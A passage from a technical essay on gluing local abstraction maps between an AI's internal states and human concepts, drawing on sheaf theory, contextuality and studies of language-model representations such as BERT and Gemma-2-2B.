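- The reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to the source's answer and gives "pie".

With 20 statements, the positional mechanism controlled the output almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the network's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms did more of the work. All three could influence the same answer, and they strengthened or weakened one another depending on how close together they pointed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore add the mechanisms together instead of choosing among them. The score of statement *i* is

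$$w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The three mechanisms point to statements *i<sub>P</sub>*, *i<sub>L</sub>* and *i<sub>R</sub>*. The positional term is a bell curve centred on *i<sub>P</sub>* that spreads over neighbouring statements and is widest in the middle of the list. The other two terms raise the scores of only *i<sub>L</sub>* and *i<sub>R</sub>* respectively, each by a weight that depends on the statement's position.

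With weights fitted for Gemma-2-2B on 70% of the 8,000 combinations of positions, the mixture scored 0.95 on held-out combinations, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 that comes from giving every statement the same probability. A version of the mixture with a sharp positional term instead of a bell curve scored about 0.85.

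The weights come from one set of inputs and the test from another, so this result avoids the main objection to a partition found after the fact. The mixture still holds only for a limited range of inputs. It remained a good description when the researchers inserted small amounts of filler between the statements. With 10,000 words and word fragments of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first statement.

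## When local maps can be joined into one

Where the validity regions of two local maps overlap, both maps give a reading of the same state. If the readings match, we can reasonably treat the maps as pieces of one larger map. Joining them this way is called gluing, and sheaf theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when it works.

### Agreement on overlaps

A cover of a set of states is a collection of regions that together contain every state in the set. Restricting a map to a smaller region means keeping only its readings for the states in that region. Two maps agree on an overlap if their restrictions to it are the same.

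Suppose that regions *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R<sub>n</sub>* cover a set *S* of states, that each local map τ<sub>i</sub> assigns every state in *R<sub>i</sub>* a value from one shared set of human-level values, and that every two local maps agree where their regions overlap. Then exactly one map τ on *S* agrees with each τ<sub>i</sub> on *R<sub>i</sub>*. For any state *s*, τ(*s*) is the value that τ<sub>i</sub> assigns to *s*, where *R<sub>i</sub>* is any region containing *s*. The choice of region makes no difference because the local maps agree on overlaps. No other map agrees with all the local maps, because every state lies in some region, and the local map there fixes its value.

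Olivieri and Hernández (2026), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, set out the general condition. For each region *U*, let 𝓕(*U*) be the set of descriptions allowed on *U*. For each smaller region *V* inside *U*, let ρ with upper index *U* and lower index *V* be the restriction from *U* to *V*. A system of this kind is a presheaf. Now take a cover of *U* by regions *U<sub>i</sub>*, with one description *s<sub>i</sub>* from each 𝓕(*U<sub>i</sub>*), and suppose that

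$$\rho^{U_i}_{U_i\cap U_j}(s_i)=\rho^{U_j}_{U_i\cap U_j}(s_j)\qquad\text{for all } i,j$$

The presheaf is a sheaf if, whenever this holds, exactly one *s* in 𝓕(*U*) restricts to every *s<sub>i</sub>*. The argument above shows that functions into a fixed set always form a sheaf. Abstraction maps also have to pass the consistency test, so they may not form one.

### Joining maps 1 and 2

In the patient example, map 1 takes "alive" (L) from the heartbeat H, and map 2 takes it from brain function B. Both take "recovery possible" (M) from P. Both maps are valid in the two states where B = H, and they agree there.

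| (B, H) | Maps that pass | Joined reading of L |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | both | 1 |
| (0, 0) | both | 0 |
| (0, 1) | map 2 only | 0 |
| (1, 0) | map 1 only | 0 |

The joined map is therefore L = B and H. American law has a similar rule. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute from around 1980, a person is dead after either irreversibly losing circulation and breathing or irreversibly losing all functions of the entire brain, so a person is alive only if neither loss has occurred. The match is not exact, because the joined map gives L = 0 as soon as the heart stops, even if a doctor restarts it a minute later.

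There is only very weak evidence that gluing has found the right concept. In the AI's model, P also equals B and H. The joined map computes L and M by the same formula, so the human's law M = L can't fail.

The maps were certain to agree wherever both pass. A map passes only where its L equals its M, and M always comes from P, so every map's L equals P inside its own validity region. A third map, which classifies patients as alive exactly when their ventilator is running, also glues to maps 1 and 2 without conflict. It passes for a ventilated patient with brain function and for an unventilated patient without it.

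A real test needs another human law about L that involves something other than P. One candidate is that wounds heal in the living and not in the dead. Let W be 1 if wounds heal, so the law is W = L, and suppose that healing in the AI's model needs only a heartbeat, so W = H. (Critics of the neurological standard point out that a ventilated body can heal wounds after brain function has ended.) In state (0, 1), recovery is impossible, which requires L = 0, but wounds heal, which requires L = 1, so no reading of L satisfies both laws. The joined map now holds in only three of the four states. It fails for the ventilated patient without brain function, the case that made "alive" hard to apply.

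### Interventions that cross from one region to another

Even when local maps agree and each passes every test within its own region, the joined map can fail. Suppose, for example, that a building has five floors, which the AI's model represents as states *a* to *e*, and a lift that always goes up two floors. The human's model has one variable, the floor number, and one law, which is that a ride adds 2.

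| State | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower map | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Upper map | | | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The only ride within the lower map's region goes from *a* to *c*, and the reading correctly rises from 1 to 3. The only ride within the upper map's region goes from *c* to *e*, and the reading rises from 3 to 5. The maps agree at *c*, where they overlap. But on a ride from *b* to *d*, the human's law predicts 4 and the joined map gives 7. Neither local test included this ride, because it starts in one region and ends in the other.

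Maps that pass the test for every intervention within a region form a presheaf, since a map that passes on a region also passes on any part of it. They do not form a sheaf, because passing on each part does not guarantee passing on the whole. Joining the maps is safe if every allowed intervention starts and ends within a single region. Otherwise, researchers have to separately test interventions that cross from one region to another. For example, checking one map on patients without ventilators and another on patients with them does not show what happens when a doctor switches a ventilator on.

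### Different human models

The gluing argument also assumes that all the local maps use the same human-level variables, and the consistency test assumes one set of human laws. People often use different models in different circumstances. A falling object accelerates at about 9.81 m/s² near the ground but about 8.7 m/s² at the height of the International Space Station, so two maps may agree perfectly about the positions of objects while the laws that go with them differ. Joining the maps requires a human model that covers both cases, such as Newton's law of gravity, and gluing does not produce that model.

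If two maps use different variables, we can compare them only on the variables they share. Suppose one map covers life and pain, and another covers life and the chance of recovery. They may agree about life wherever they overlap, but the joined map still can't compute pain in the region where only the second map holds.

An alternative is to leave the local models separate. *PROMETHEUS* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes a system that extracts causal claims from a body of research and arranges them as an atlas of overlapping local models. In the literature on warming oceans, for example, one group of studies may emphasize heat stress and migration, another the disruption of food webs, and a third the resilience of particular species. The system records where such models agree, contradict one another or lack enough evidence to compare, without merging them into one causal graph. That suits a researcher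 who wants to know where the disagreements are, but an agent choosing between two actions still needs a way to compare outcomes that fall under different local models.

### Transition functions

Sometimes maps agree only after relabelling. The perverse map described earlier marks living patients as dead and dead ones as alive (L = 1 − B and M = 1 − P). It disagrees with map 2 in every state, but swapping 0 and 1 turns its readings into map 2's. Both maps satisfy M = L in the same states, so the law is no reason to prefer either labelling. The choice matters for a utility function, because one that rewards L = 1 would reward death under the perverse map.

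A transition function *g<sub>ij</sub>* turns the readings of map *j* into those of map *i*, so that τ<sub>i</sub>(*s*) = *g<sub>ij</sub>*(τ<sub>j</sub>(*s*)) for every state *s* in their overlap. Where three regions overlap, converting directly must give the same result as converting through the third map:

$$g_{ik}=g_{ij}\circ g_{jk}$$

For example, suppose three maps give temperature in Celsius, kelvin and Fahrenheit. Converting from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15, and converting from kelvin to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8 and then subtracts 459.67. Doing both in that order multiplies the Celsius reading by 1.8 and adds 32, which is the direct conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

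If all three conversions are exact at a state in the triple overlap, the condition holds automatically for the readings at that state. It can fail when people estimate the conversions from different samples. Converting a patient's temperature by way of kelvin might then give 98.9 °F, while converting it directly gives 98.6 °F.

Once the transition functions are known, one can join two maps by choosing one map's vocabulary and translating the other map into it. This assumes that the translation also holds outside the region where the maps overlap. If a Celsius map and a Fahrenheit map overlap only between 0 °C and 40 °C, the overlap determines the conversion only for those temperatures. Applying the same formula at 200 °C is extrapolation, however well the maps agree within the overlap. With more than two maps, one can translate each into its neighbour's vocabulary in turn, but this may fail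 if the regions form a loop.

### Networks of causal abstractions

*Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) applies sheaf theory to a group of agents that each have their own causal model of the same system. Each node in the network is one agent's model, and each edge links a finer model to a coarser one. Each edge has a matrix *V* that converts values of the coarse variables into values of the fine ones, and the transpose of *V* converts fine values into coarse ones. A network is consistent if going from coarse to fine and back always returns the original values, which means that *V*<sup>⊤</sup>*V* is the identity matrix for every edge.

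Each agent holds a probability distribution over its own variables. A global section assigns a distribution χ to every node so that, for each edge between a fine model *i* and a coarse model *j*,

$$\chi_i=\text{the distribution of } V_{ij}X_j,\qquad\text{where } X_j \text{ follows } \chi_j$$

This is stricter than ordinary abstraction, which only requires the fine distribution to determine the coarse one. Here the coarse distribution also has to determine the fine one. As a result, no model in a global section can vary in more independent directions than the coarsest model has variables.

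Their example with three models shows the drawback. Model 1 has variables x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>. Model 2 contains x<sub>2</sub> and the sum 0.83x<sub>1</sub> + 0.56x<sub>3</sub>. Model 3 contains x<sub>1</sub> and the sum 0.29x<sub>2</sub> + 0.96x<sub>3</sub>. Models 2 and 3 start with exactly the distributions that these formulas give for model 1, so both already summarize it accurately. Each model then repeatedly mixes its own distribution with translated versions of its neighbours'. After 100 rounds the three distributions fit together, but each has collapsed onto a line.

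This follows from the matrices. Any state of model 1 that comes from model 2 has x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> in the ratio 0.83 to 0.56, and any state that comes from model 3 has x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> in the ratio 0.29 to 0.96. Only multiples of (0.83, 0.17, 0.56) satisfy both. If the coarse node were a person's model and the fine node an AI's, a global section would similarly require the AI's model to contain no variation beyond what the person's variables capture, which would defeat the purpose of having a finer model.

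The finance experiment used daily returns of American industry portfolios, divided into either five broad industries or ten narrower ones. D'Acunto and colleagues simulated five trading agents. The coarsest agent's model covered only the five broad industries and mixed three scenarios: a downturn based on 2022, a mixed market based on 2023 and an upturn based on 2020. They generated the other four agents' distributions from this one, so a global section existed by construction. Given the distributions and how the industries group together, their algorithm correctly recovered which models were abstractions of which, although its matrices contained small numerical errors.

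Those small errors changed the agents' investments. With the true matrices, one agent that balanced return against risk spread 35% of its money evenly over three industries and 65% evenly over three others. With the learned matrices, it put roughly 35% into a single industry and 65% into another. D'Acunto and colleagues regard the difference as largely superficial because the two portfolios are nearly equivalent at the level of broad industries, though they accept that the results in a real market could differ. This is a risk for value transfer, because when a coarse model treats several detailed options as equal, a tiny error in the map can decide which of them an optimizer picks.

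The framework aligns distributions that several agents already hold and does not supply human concepts. If no agent's model has a variable for "alive", the network cannot add one. Agreement between the agents also doesn't show that they are right. D'Acunto and colleagues reject a single true causal model behind the network, and their method needs no data from interventions, so it can have the same weakness that allowed the perverse map to pass. For Gaussian distributions centred on zero, for instance, a matrix fits equally well with all its signs reversed. That reversal could make a value that favours more of some quantity favour less of it.

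### Approximate agreement

Readings from real data rarely match exactly. If two numerical maps differ by at most ε on their overlap, averaging them there gives a joined map that is within ε/2 of each. But the joined reading can jump by up to ε/2 at the edge of the overlap, even though the state has barely changed, and an agent that maximizes the reading has a reason to cross that edge. Errors can also accumulate when people calibrate each map against its neighbour. In a row of ten maps, if each of the nine conversions is off by up to 0.1 degrees, the last map may be off by up to 0.9 degrees relative to the first.

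Olivieri and Hernández turn approximate gluing into a test of whether a scientific theory still holds in new conditions. They define a source regime where the theory works, a target regime where it may not, and an overlap between them. They fit each candidate law to the source data and separately to the target data, then compare the two fitted versions on the overlap. The difference is the gluing error *G*. It is one part of a total score, and the candidate with the lowest score wins:

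$$R_s+R_o+1.5R_t+1.5G+2C+1.5P+0.25K$$

*R<sub>s</sub>*, *R<sub>o</sub>* and *R<sub>t</sub>* are prediction errors in the source, overlap and target regimes, from a single fit to all three. *C* penalizes violations of constraints such as the speed-of-light limit, and *P* penalizes a law that does not reduce to the old theory where the old theory worked. *K* penalizes changes to the theory, and is about 0.5 for a correction within the old theory's language and about 1.6 for a law that introduces something new. Olivieri and Hernández set the weights and the values of *K* by hand.

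The main example is the addition of velocities. In Galileo's physics, velocities *u* and *v* in the same direction add up to *u* + *v*. In relativity the result is (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. When both velocities are 1% of the speed of light, the two results differ by about 0.01%. When both are 60%, simple addition gives 1.2 times the speed of light, while the relativistic rule gives 0.88 times. In the test, simple addition scored 3.870, a polynomial correction to it scored 0.771, and the relativistic rule scored 0.401. Almost all of the 0.401 is the penalty for introducing a new kind of law.

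The full benchmark has 30 cases, five for each of six theory changes. Three of the changes need only a correction within the old language, as when a pendulum swings too widely for the small-angle formula. The other three need a new kind of law. The table shows how often various scores picked the intended candidate, and how often they at least picked the right kind of change.

| Score used for ranking | Intended candidate (of 30) | Right kind of change (of 30) |
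|---|---|---|
| Full score | 27 | 30 |
| Target error only | 27 | 27 |
| All three prediction errors | 27 | 27 |
| All three prediction errors and gluing | 27 | 30 |
| Full score without gluing | 29 | 29 |

Adding the gluing error to the prediction errors helps to identify the kind of change. But removing it from the full score gives the right candidate in two more cases and the right kind in only one fewer. Olivieri and Hernández attribute this mainly to noisy data on gases and argue that it is not evidence against gluing. There are too few cases to tell how much gluing contributes. The task was also fairly easy, since each case had only three to five candidates and the right one was always among them.

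The gluing error also fails to detect some wrong laws. A law with no adjustable parameters makes the same predictions whichever data it is fitted to, so its gluing error is zero however wrong it is. As with the ventilator map, agreement on an overlap shows that the pieces are compatible, but showing that they are correct requires other evidence.

### Paraphrases in language models

Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, look for this kind of agreement inside language models. When two sentences state the same fact in different words, their activations should have something in common. Grant and Wang link such sentences in a graph and find the 20 directions in activation space along which linked sentences differ least. They test whether these directions alone can identify the right fact among others of the same type, using facts that were not used to choose the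 directions. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 64.5% for the full activations.

Linking all the paraphrases of a fact, rather than only pairs of them, raised accuracy by a further 6.5 percentage points. This supports the idea that many local comparisons can jointly identify something stable. However, the experiment used the same map for every sentence, so it does not show that different local maps can be joined. The choice of map also mattered little, since random projections still gave 74.2% accuracy.

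Grant and Wang tried a separate map for each sentence, with a fitted rotation to translate between linked sentences. Following these translations around closed loops left mismatches that did not differ significantly from those for randomly shuffled paraphrases. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that distinct local maps in a language model fit together better than chance.

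## When local maps agree pairwise but no single map exists

Translating local maps into one vocabulary can fail when their regions form a loop, even if every translation is exact on its overlap. A joint description can also be impossible when the maps cover different concepts and people can read those concepts only a few at a time. In both cases every comparison between two neighbours succeeds, and the problem appears only when someone combines them all.

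### A concept that reverses around a loop

Suppose a rod with one red end lies on a table, and the AI's state is the bearing of the red end. A person thinks of one end as the front, and the concept to map is "the red end is in front". Three local maps cover different bearings, and each has its own rule for which end is the front.

| Map | Reads 1 (red end in front) | Reads 0 (red end behind) |
|---|---|---|
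| 1 | 0° to 80° | 180° to 260° |
| 2 | 60° to 140° | 240° to 320° |
| 3 | 120° to 200° | 300° to 20° |

Maps 1 and 2 agree wherever they overlap, as do maps 2 and 3, but maps 3 and 1 disagree wherever they overlap. At 10°, for example, map 1 gives the label 1 and map 3 gives the label 0. So two of the transition functions leave the labels unchanged, and the third swaps 0 and 1.

Swapping 0 and 1 in map 3 makes it agree with map 1, but it then disagrees with map 2. Every other choice of labels also leaves at least one disagreement. Let +1 stand for a transition that keeps the labels and −1 for one that swaps them. The product around the loop is −1. Relabelling a map changes the sign of both transitions that involve it, so the product stays at −1, but it would have to be +1 for all three maps to agree. Shavit (2026), in *Binding-Motivated Contextuality*, uses the same rule for loops of any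 length: the signs that a single labelling produces always multiply to +1. Relabelling can therefore remove only an even number of swaps.

This requires that no state lie in all three regions, because exact transition functions always fit together at such a state.

The swap matters if someone wants the red end in front. Suppose the rod turns slowly from 10° to 190°, and an agent starts with map 1 and moves to the next map at each overlap. The reading stays 1 throughout. But map 1 also covers 190°, where its reading is 0. So whether the agent counts the final state as good depends on how it got there.

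The loop rules out only a function that matches every local map after relabelling. Other functions on the whole state space do exist. For example, one assigns 1 to angles from 0° up to 180° and 0 to the rest. It matches maps 1 and 2 everywhere, but it contradicts map 3 on the overlap with map 1, and its value flips when the rod turns slightly past 180°.

### Three concepts that always disagree

The mathematician Ernst Specker described a different obstruction in a 1960 parable, which *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) connects to later work in physics. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks which of them contain a gem. Each suitor must then open two boxes that he predicted would be both full or both empty. One is always full and the other empty, whichever two he opens. Nobody can open all three.

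The boxes can stand for any three yes/no concepts, A, B and C, that people can read only two at a time. An evaluator might put two questions to an AI system in each test, for example, because a third question would make it a different test. The results are:

| Concepts read | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

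Each concept looks stable on its own. A equals 1 in half of the cases, whether someone reads it with B or with C. If the frequencies match across contexts, they must be one half. Suppose A equals 1 with frequency *p*. B always differs from A, so it equals 1 with frequency 1 − *p*. C always differs from B, so its frequency is *p*. But A also always differs from C, so its frequency is 1 − *p*. Hence *p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = ½.

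No assignment of values to all three concepts fits these results, because two of any three yes/no values must be equal. Of the eight possible assignments, two give all three concepts the same value, and the other six make exactly two of the three pairs disagree. Any mixture of assignments therefore satisfies

$$\tfrac13\big[\Pr(A\neq B)+\Pr(B\neq C)+\Pr(A\neq C)\big]\;\le\;\tfrac23$$

The results can break this limit without being perfect. No joint distribution exists if every pair disagrees 80% of the time, but one does exist if the rate is 60%.

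Swapping the labels of B makes A agree with B and B agree with C, so only A and C disagree. As with the rod, there is an odd number of swaps around the loop. But the rod involves three maps of one concept, and each map gives a definite reading for every state it covers. Here there are three concepts, and no set of values for them fits the observations.

### Contextuality and its three strengths

Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, give the general definition. In their setting, a context is a set of quantities that someone can measure together. An empirical model supplies a probability distribution *e<sub>C</sub>* for each context *C*, and any two contexts must give the same distribution for the quantities they share. The model is contextual if there is no probability distribution *d* over complete assignments such that

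$$\sum_{s'\,:\,s'|_C=s} d(s')=e_C(s)\qquad\text{for every context } C \text{ and every } s$$

Here *s* assigns values to the quantities in *C*, *s′* assigns values to all the quantities, and *s′|<sub>C</sub>* is the part of *s′* that concerns *C*. In the terms of the previous section, assignments of values satisfy the sheaf condition, but probability distributions over them may not.

Abramsky and Brandenburger distinguish three strengths of contextuality, using examples from quantum physics. The first two examples have four yes/no quantities, a, a′, b and b′, and each context pairs one of the a's with one of the b's.

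In Bell's example, the exact probabilities rule out a joint distribution. Measurements a and b always agree, a′ and b disagree a quarter of the time, and so do a and b′. In a joint distribution, a′ and b′ could then disagree at most half of the time (¼ + 0 + ¼), but they disagree three quarters of the time. The possible results alone don't rule out a joint distribution, because every possible result for a pair is part of some complete assignment that the other pairs also allow.

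Hardy's example is stronger because it needs only a list of which results are possible. Every combination of results for a and b can occur. But a′ and b are never both 0, a and b′ are never both 0, and a′ and b′ are never both 1. If someone observes a = 0 and b = 0, then a′ and b′ would both have to be 1, which never happens. So this observation does not fit into any complete assignment, although other observations do.

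In the strongest case, no complete assignment of outcomes fits. The example of Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger has three places, with a choice at each between two measurements, X and Y, that give 0 or 1. If all three measurements are X, the number of 1s is always even. If one is X and two are Y, it is always odd. Adding the 1s across the three contexts with one X and two Ys therefore gives an odd total. In a complete assignment, this total includes each Y twice and each X once, so the number of 1s among the three Xs would have to be odd, which contradicts the first rule.

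The three concepts that always disagree also have this strongest form of contextuality. (Standard quantum measurements can't produce this pattern, because if each pair of three such measurements can be made together, all three can.) The contextual fraction measures the degree of contextuality as the smallest share of the results that a mixture of complete assignments must leave unexplained. It is 1 in the strongest case. If each pair of concepts disagrees 80% of the time, the fraction is 0.4. A mixture in which each pair disagrees two thirds of the time, the maximum possible, can account for 60% of the results, and the pairs always disagree in the other 40% (0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8).

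### A cohomological test and its blind spots

For a small number of concepts, linear programming can determine whether a single map exists. With three yes/no concepts, the task is to find eight nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and reproduce the frequencies of every pair. *The Cohomology of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (Abramsky, Mansfield and Barbosa, 2011) proposes a different test based on cohomology, a branch of mathematics that studies what prevents local pieces from joining. The version it uses requires only solving ordinary equations.

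The test starts from one observation in one context and checks whether it can be extended to the others under a weakened definition of extension. A true extension would choose one possible result in each context, with matching values for shared concepts. The test requires only a combination of possible results in each context, with whole-number weights that may be negative. For each shared concept, the total weight on each value must match across contexts. If no such combinations exist, the observation has no true extension.

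For the three concepts that always disagree, there are six weights, one for each possible result:

| Concepts read | Weight on (0, 1) | Weight on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | *p* | *q* |
| B and C | *r* | *t* |
| C and A | *v* | *w* |

In the last row, C comes first, so matching the totals for A gives *p* = *w* and *q* = *v*. Matching the totals for B gives *p* = *t* and *q* = *r*, and matching those for C gives *t* = *v* and *r* = *w*, so all six weights are equal. But starting from the observation A = 0, B = 1 means setting *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so there is no solution, and the test correctly detects an obstruction.

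In Hardy's example, the test misses the obstruction. Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, one can choose a′ = 1 and b′ = 0 without any conflict in the contexts that contain a′. The remaining context then needs a = 0 and b′ = 0, which never occur together. The test can imitate this impossible result with

$$(0,1)+(1,0)-(1,1)$$

where each bracket lists the values of a and b′. For a, the weight on 0 is 1 and the weights on 1 cancel. The same is true for b′. All the totals match, so the test reports a zero obstruction, although no complete assignment contains the original observation.

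Negative weights make a zero result inconclusive. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that every empirical model, however contextual, has a joint distribution if negative probabilities are allowed. For the three concepts that always disagree, one can give weight ¼ to each of the six mixed assignments and −¼ to each of the two all-equal assignments. Every pair then has exactly the right frequencies. But these weights cannot describe a collection of AI states, because no state can make up −25% of a collection.

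Abramsky and colleagues knew their test was incomplete, but conjectured that it would still detect every case of the strongest kind if the contexts were suitably symmetric and connected. Carù's *On the Cohomology of Contextuality* (2017) disproved this with an example in which two people each choose between two measurements with four possible results. No complete assignment fits, but the test gives zero for every observation. The test also uses only the list of possible results, so it misses Bell's example.

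The sign test for the rod has no such gap. When the signs multiply to +1 around every loop, a consistent relabelling always exists.

### What contextuality would imply about an AI's model

Contextual results do not by themselves show that an AI's model is strange. A joint distribution for A, B and C is guaranteed if three things are true:

1. The AI's full state fixes the value of each concept, so that A = τ<sub>A</sub>(*s*), B = τ<sub>B</sub>(*s*) and C = τ<sub>C</sub>(*s*).
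2. Each of these functions is the same in every context, whichever other concept someone reads.
3. The distribution of states is the same in every context.

The joint distribution then comes from counting states:

$$\Pr(A=a,\,B=b,\,C=c)=\Pr\big(\tau_A(s)=a,\ \tau_B(s)=b,\ \tau_C(s)=c\big)$$

and it gives the right frequencies for each pair. Contextuality therefore shows that at least one of the three premises is false, but it does not show which one.

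The state might leave the values to chance. Liang and colleagues point out that a suitor could explain the boxes this way, with each pair coming out (0, 1) or (1, 0) at random. A language model that picks its first answer at random and then gives the opposite answer to the next question would produce the same table. But chance alone isn't enough to explain the table. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that a joint distribution still exists if, once the state is known, the readings are independent of each other and the chances for each concept don't depend on what else someone reads. The language model's answers aren't independent, because a single random choice determines both.

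The function that detects A may differ between contexts. Researchers might train one detector for A on examples labelled for A and B, and another on examples labelled for A and C. Both detectors could report A in half of the cases and still respond to different features of the AI's state, so comparing how often they report A would not reveal the difference.

The states may also differ between tests. Suppose that a state is a list of values for A, B and C. Tests of A with B and of B with C use the states (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), while tests of A with C use (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). In each test, the two states occur equally often. Every pair then disagrees whenever it is tested, although each concept is a fixed function of the state. A question that changes the AI's state before the answer has the same effect, as would a hidden mechanism that let the seer move the gems after hearing which boxes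 a suitor had chosen.

With an artificial network, researchers can avoid the problem by recording the activations from a run and applying the maps for A, B and C to the same recording. Counting the results gives a joint distribution, so abstraction maps that all apply to the same states can't produce contextuality. Contextuality can arise when people rely on the system's answers or use different runs for different pairs of concepts. The loop of the rod is harder to avoid, since all three of its maps are fixed functions of the state.

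### Contextuality in a language model

Answers from a language model usually violate even the condition that each concept have the same frequency in every context. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, had to deal with this when they looked for contextuality in BERT. They used a template with two nouns and three adjectives. One instance begins "There is an apple and a strawberry" and continues in one of three ways:

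- One of them is red, and the same one is round.
- One of them is round, and the same one is sweet.
- One of them is sweet, and the other one is red.

In each version they replaced the first reference with a blank and took BERT's probabilities for "apple" and "strawberry", rescaled to sum to 1. If BERT gives "apple" a probability of 0.6 in the first version, then "red" and "round" both refer to the apple with probability 0.6 and both to the strawberry with probability 0.4. The two mixed results, in which one word refers to the apple and the other to the strawberry, get probability 0.

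Lo and colleagues took adjectives and nouns from the Simple English Wikipedia. They found 866,108 suitable pairs of nouns and, for each pair, used the five most frequent adjectives that the two nouns shared. Five adjectives can fill the three adjective positions in 60 ways, which makes 51,966,480 instances.

The frequencies for each adjective match across contexts only if BERT gives both nouns exactly 50% every time. Lo and colleagues therefore used two criteria that allow for a mismatch. The corrected sheaf criterion compares the contextual fraction with the signalling fraction, which is the smallest share of the results that must come from a model with mismatched frequencies. With this template, an instance passes if each noun's probability stays between about 41.7% and 58.3% in all three versions. The other criterion comes from Contextuality-by-Default, a framework that treats "red" in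 two contexts as two different variables. This criterion codes the apple as +1 and the strawberry as −1, then adds up how far each adjective's average shifts between its two contexts. An instance passes if the total is below 2.

| Criterion | Contextual instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected sheaf criterion | 77,118 | 0.148% |
| Contextuality-by-Default | 36,938,948 | 71.1% |

The larger figure is less impressive than it looks, because in most instances BERT gave the same noun a probability near 100% in all three versions, which puts the total shift very close to 2. If it gives "apple" 99%, 98% and 97%, for example, the total is 1.96, and the instance counts as contextual even though "apple" is BERT's top answer each time. Tiny differences between near-certain answers can therefore determine whether an instance counts as contextual.

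The contradiction also comes from the template. If all three versions described the same two fruits, the red one would be round, the round one would be sweet, and the sweet one would not be red. BERT fills only one blank per version, and the words "same" and "other" determine the second referent. The contextual fraction is therefore 1 for every instance, regardless of BERT's output, and a program that filled the blanks by tossing a coin would count as perfectly contextual under both criteria. The criteria measure only how BERT's probabilities differ from 50%.

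This probably explains why contextuality was more common for nouns with similar meanings. Among the 1% most similar pairs, the shares rose to 0.50% and 81.83%. Lo and colleagues derive a formula in which BERT's preference between two nouns tends to shrink as their internal representations get closer, and a weaker preference makes the corrected sheaf criterion easier to meet.

They take their results as a sign that quantum methods may help with language tasks. The experiment gives no reason to think that maps for "red", "round" and "sweet" cannot all apply to one network state, because BERT processed three different texts and its states therefore differed between contexts by design. A better test would let the system give both answers in each pair freely. Shavit proposes an experiment of this kind for people, with two separate yes/no judgements per pairing, but has not yet run it.

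### Comparing the remedies

The remedy depends on the cause. If different tests simply used different states, the concepts need no repair, and researchers should apply all the maps to the same states. If the maps themselves conflict, researchers have three main options.

**Index the concept by context.** "A when read with B" and "A when read with C" become separate variables. This always removes the contradiction, but a value that mentions A must now specify which version counts, and the agent has to keep track of the context. Kim (2026), in *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models*, gives a lower limit on how much an extra variable *M* must carry if it is the only route by which the context *K* affects an output *O* once the shared state *S* is known:

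$$I(K;O\mid S)\;\le\;I(K;M\mid S)\;\le\;H(M\mid S)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the context gives about the output when the state is known. The middle term is the information that *M* carries about the context, and the right side is the uncertainty about *M*, both given the state. In Kim's example, people judge whether they have seen an item before. At the same memory strength, they say "old" 80% of the time under one system of rewards and 20% under another. If both systems are equally common, the lower limit is 0.28 bits, but the extra variable needs a full bit because it has to distinguish the two systems.

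*Contextuality as an External Bookkeeping Cost under Fixed Shared-State Semantics* (Kim, 2026) uses a similar quantity, which measures whether results depend on context. The paper interprets it as a cost of contextuality, but contextuality is a different property. If we record only the first and second answers for the three concepts that always disagree, every context gives "no, yes" and "yes, no" equally often, so the quantity is zero even though the example is as contextual as possible.

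For an agent that acts, the larger problem with indexing is that the agent may be able to choose the context. With the rod at 190°, it can get the reading it wants by using map 3 instead of map 1.

**Splitting the concept** replaces it with new concepts that each have one meaning everywhere, as when "alive" becomes "has a heartbeat" and "has brain function". In the example of the three concepts, it is enough to split A into A<sub>1</sub>, which differs from B, and A<sub>2</sub>, which differs from C. The assignments A<sub>1</sub> = 0, B = 1, C = 0, A<sub>2</sub> = 1 and their reverse then fit all the results. However, A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> always disagree, so a person who valued A has to decide which of them to value. For the rod, splitting replaces "in front" with the bearing of the red end, and the person then has to say which bearings are good. Splitting is usually safer than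 indexing when an agent can change the context, because each new concept remains a fixed function of the state.

**One option is to drop a local map.** Without the results for the pair A and C, the assignments (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) fit the other two pairs. More generally, pairwise results always have a joint distribution if the pairs form no loop and the frequencies of shared concepts match. The remaining maps keep their original meaning, but they can be wrong about the dropped context. Here they imply that A and C always agree, although the two always disagree. For the rod, dropping map 3 leaves two maps that fit together but don't cover bearings between 140° and 180° or between 320° and 360°.

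## Recognizing a state outside a map's validity region

Dropping one of several conflicting maps leaves some states without a map, and an agent that relies on the remaining maps needs to notice when it reaches such a state. Nobody has a complete list of the states in a map's validity region, so the agent has to rely on warning signs.

### Three warning signs

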